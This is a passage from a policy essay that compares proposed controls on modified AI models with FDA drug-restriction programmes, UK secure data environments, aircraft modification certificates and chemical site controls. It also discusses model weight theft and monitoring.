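- Patients can get it only in certain places, such as hospitals.
- Patients must first show that they can use it safely, for instance with a laboratory test.
- Someone monitors each patient during treatment.
- Each patient joins a registry.

These drug restrictions resemble the limits a developer can put on who uses a model, where, and for what purpose. The law also requires that the restrictions not unduly burden patients' access to the drug. Williams and colleagues' proposal for AI has no such requirement and would benefit from one, because strict filters and slow vetting can exclude many legitimate researchers.

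The manufacturer has to assess its programme, normally by 18 months, three years and seven years after approval. *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether REMS Improve Drug Safety* (2013), by the HHS Office of Inspector General, which audits the US health department, reviewed assessments of 49 programmes. The FDA had concluded that seven programmes met all their goals and 21 did not. It could not determine whether another 17 did, and reached no conclusion on the remaining four. Only one of the 19 programmes with the strictest kind of restrictions met all its goals.

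The other programmes may still have protected patients despite these figures. When the FDA found that a programme was missing its goals, it was usually because patients or doctors did not know enough about the risks. A rule that restricts a drug to hospitals may work well even if patients do badly in a survey about the drug. But the FDA often had no reliable way to find out whether the restrictions prevented harm.

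Missing data was a large part of the problem. In 23 of the 49 assessments, the manufacturer left out information that the FDA had requested. One manufacturer did not report how many pharmacies had broken the rules and lost permission to dispense its drug, or how the amount shipped compared with patients' orders. Manufacturers and health care providers said it was hard to collect data on whether pharmacies, patients and distributors complied. A downstream developer that installs its model at a customer's site will also have trouble collecting compliance data unless its contract gives it access to the logs.

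The FDA had no power to punish a manufacturer for leaving out information that it had only requested. It could act against manufacturers that missed legal requirements, such as the ten that submitted their assessments late, but it had not done so since the programme began in 2008. The Inspector General compared successive assessments and found that 19 of the 22 faults FDA reviewers had noted earlier were still there. By the end of 2011, the FDA itself had completed only one of the yearly evaluations of strict restrictions that the law required.

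An AI regulator could avoid some of this by requiring the data as a condition of approval. For example, approval for the hospital laboratory pilot could lapse automatically if the company did not deliver the login records and network check results each month. The regulator would then not have to start a legal case against a company that failed to report.

The HHS Office of Inspector General later reviewed the FDA's use of these programmes against the misuse of opioid painkillers. Nearly 47,000 people died in the opioid crisis in 2018, according to its report, *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020). The office concluded that the programmes were a poor tool for fighting the epidemic, according to Schneider's *FDA REMS program ineffective at curbing opioid misuse* (2020).

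The HHS Office of Inspector General made four recommendations, including that the FDA use the patient registry for one group of fast-acting fentanyl products to look for inappropriate prescribing. In July 2025, the office still listed all four as open. Such records, like a model's logs, are of little use if nobody searches them for misuse.

### Secure environments for sensitive data

Tax, education and benefit records are valuable for research, but even records without names can sometimes identify people. Under the Digital Economy Act 2017, the UK lets researchers study such data in accredited environments. The UK Statistics Authority separately approves the organisation that runs the environment, each researcher and each project. Researchers analyse the records inside the environment and cannot take them away. Before any results leave, trained staff check that they do not reveal information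 about an individual.

Once an environment is accredited, many projects can run in it without a new inspection of the building or network, so reviewers can concentrate on the people and the purpose. The EU's rules for micro-organisms offer a smaller advantage of the same kind: a laboratory in premises that have already qualified can get its decision in half the time. The pre-approved hosting services that a regulator might offer to AI developers would work in much the same way.

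Ben Goldacre's 2022 review for the British government, *Better, Broader, Safer*, recommended that researchers normally analyse NHS patient records in secure environments instead of receiving copies of the data. It also advised building only a few of these environments. Having only a few makes it easier to find enough skilled people to run each one well, but it carries the same risk as shared AI hosting.

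The check on results is hard to copy for AI. A statistician may take out a few tables at the end of a project, which staff can study for as long as they need, but users of the hospital laboratory's model read each answer as it appears. The closest equivalent is a managed service of the kind Anthropic's cyber programme allows, which suits a security audit much better than a doctor who needs an immediate answer.

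### Aircraft modifications

Aviation regulators, by contrast, require evidence that the changed design itself is safe. In the US and the EU, an aircraft needs a type certificate before anyone can use it commercially. A company that wants to change a certified design, even another manufacturer's, has to obtain a Supplemental Type Certificate. Williams and colleagues give the example of a firm that adds winglets to save fuel. The firm has to test how the winglets affect the whole aircraft, not just show that they are well made.

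The regulatory burden of modifying an aircraft depends on the size of the change. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on features such as weight, balance or strength. A very extensive change, such as a fundamental redesign of the flight control software, may need a new type certificate. Regulators treat medicines similarly. The maker of a generic drug has to show that it is equivalent to the original, and a major change to an approved drug needs approval before the changed version is sold.

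These certificates correspond to the low-risk route for AI. A firm must test its winglets even if it promises to carry only vetted passengers. Aviation authorities allow flights in unproven aircraft under strict limits, for example so that the manufacturer can test a new design, but an airline cannot use that permission in place of the certificate it needs.

Aircraft engineers can meet this standard because they know fairly well what to test. They calculate the load on a wing, bend the wing until it breaks, and compare the result with decades of flight records. AI developers have no comparable method, so a regulator that demanded the aviation standard would in effect ban many useful specialist models. The regulator could still adopt the aviation rule that whoever makes a modification must test the whole system, since a model and a tool that are each harmless alone can be dangerous together.

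### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

About a fifth of the intermediates checked in 2019 were not under proper control, which a critic could take as evidence that a mitigation route would fail. The finding is a better argument for inspecting sites than for refusing to accept controls in place of proof of safety. Full hazard testing of every intermediate would be expensive and would often involve animals, for substances that hardly anyone should ever touch. Rejecting every drug that needs restrictions would harm patients who have no other treatment. In both chemicals and medicines, the authorities had accepted many incomplete documents before anyone examined them closely.

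The comparison is weakest for theft. A cracked valve releases only some of a plant's chemical, but someone who copies a model's weights gets the whole model, and the owner may not notice because the original is still there. The thief can then share it with any number of people at almost no cost. Micro-organisms are the closest case because they multiply after an escape, but they need suitable conditions to survive, while a file can remain usable on a disk for years.

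The number of sites therefore matters more for models than for chemicals. If 100 hospitals each hold the weights of the same model, and each independently has a 1% chance per year of having them stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a given year is about 63%.

A chemical stored at 100 well-run sites might have a few small leaks, but if 100 hospitals each hold a copy of a model, the first theft could make the controls at the other 99 largely irrelevant. A regulator should therefore judge the total number of copies as well as each site, and might prefer one well-guarded server that many hospitals can reach. Williams and colleagues note that EU food businesses have to know who supplied each product and whom they supplied it to. A similar record for models would help a regulator trace a stolen one.

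Users also adapt to safeguards, unlike chemicals. A maintained seal that holds a solvent today will probably hold it tomorrow, but a new jailbreak can defeat a filter overnight. Opioids are the closest parallel among these cases because some people actively try to get round the restrictions, and the Inspector General judged the FDA's opioid programmes a poor tool. AI regulators should therefore require new attack tests much more often than the FDA requires assessments.

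Finally, AI regulators have few verified cases of harm from modified models to study. The FDA had tens of thousands of deaths a year to study and still struggled to show what its opioid programmes had achieved. Manufacturers had followed trends across the whole population without comparing the patients of doctors who took the training with those of doctors who did not. An AI regulator has even less chance of learning from outcomes alone. It could introduce restrictions at some sites before others and compare the sites on events common enough to measure, such as blocked requests, shared logins and legitimate work that staff had to abandon. It could also copy the EU's register of laboratory accidents and include near misses, so that developers learn of a failed sandbox in another country before their own fails in the same way.
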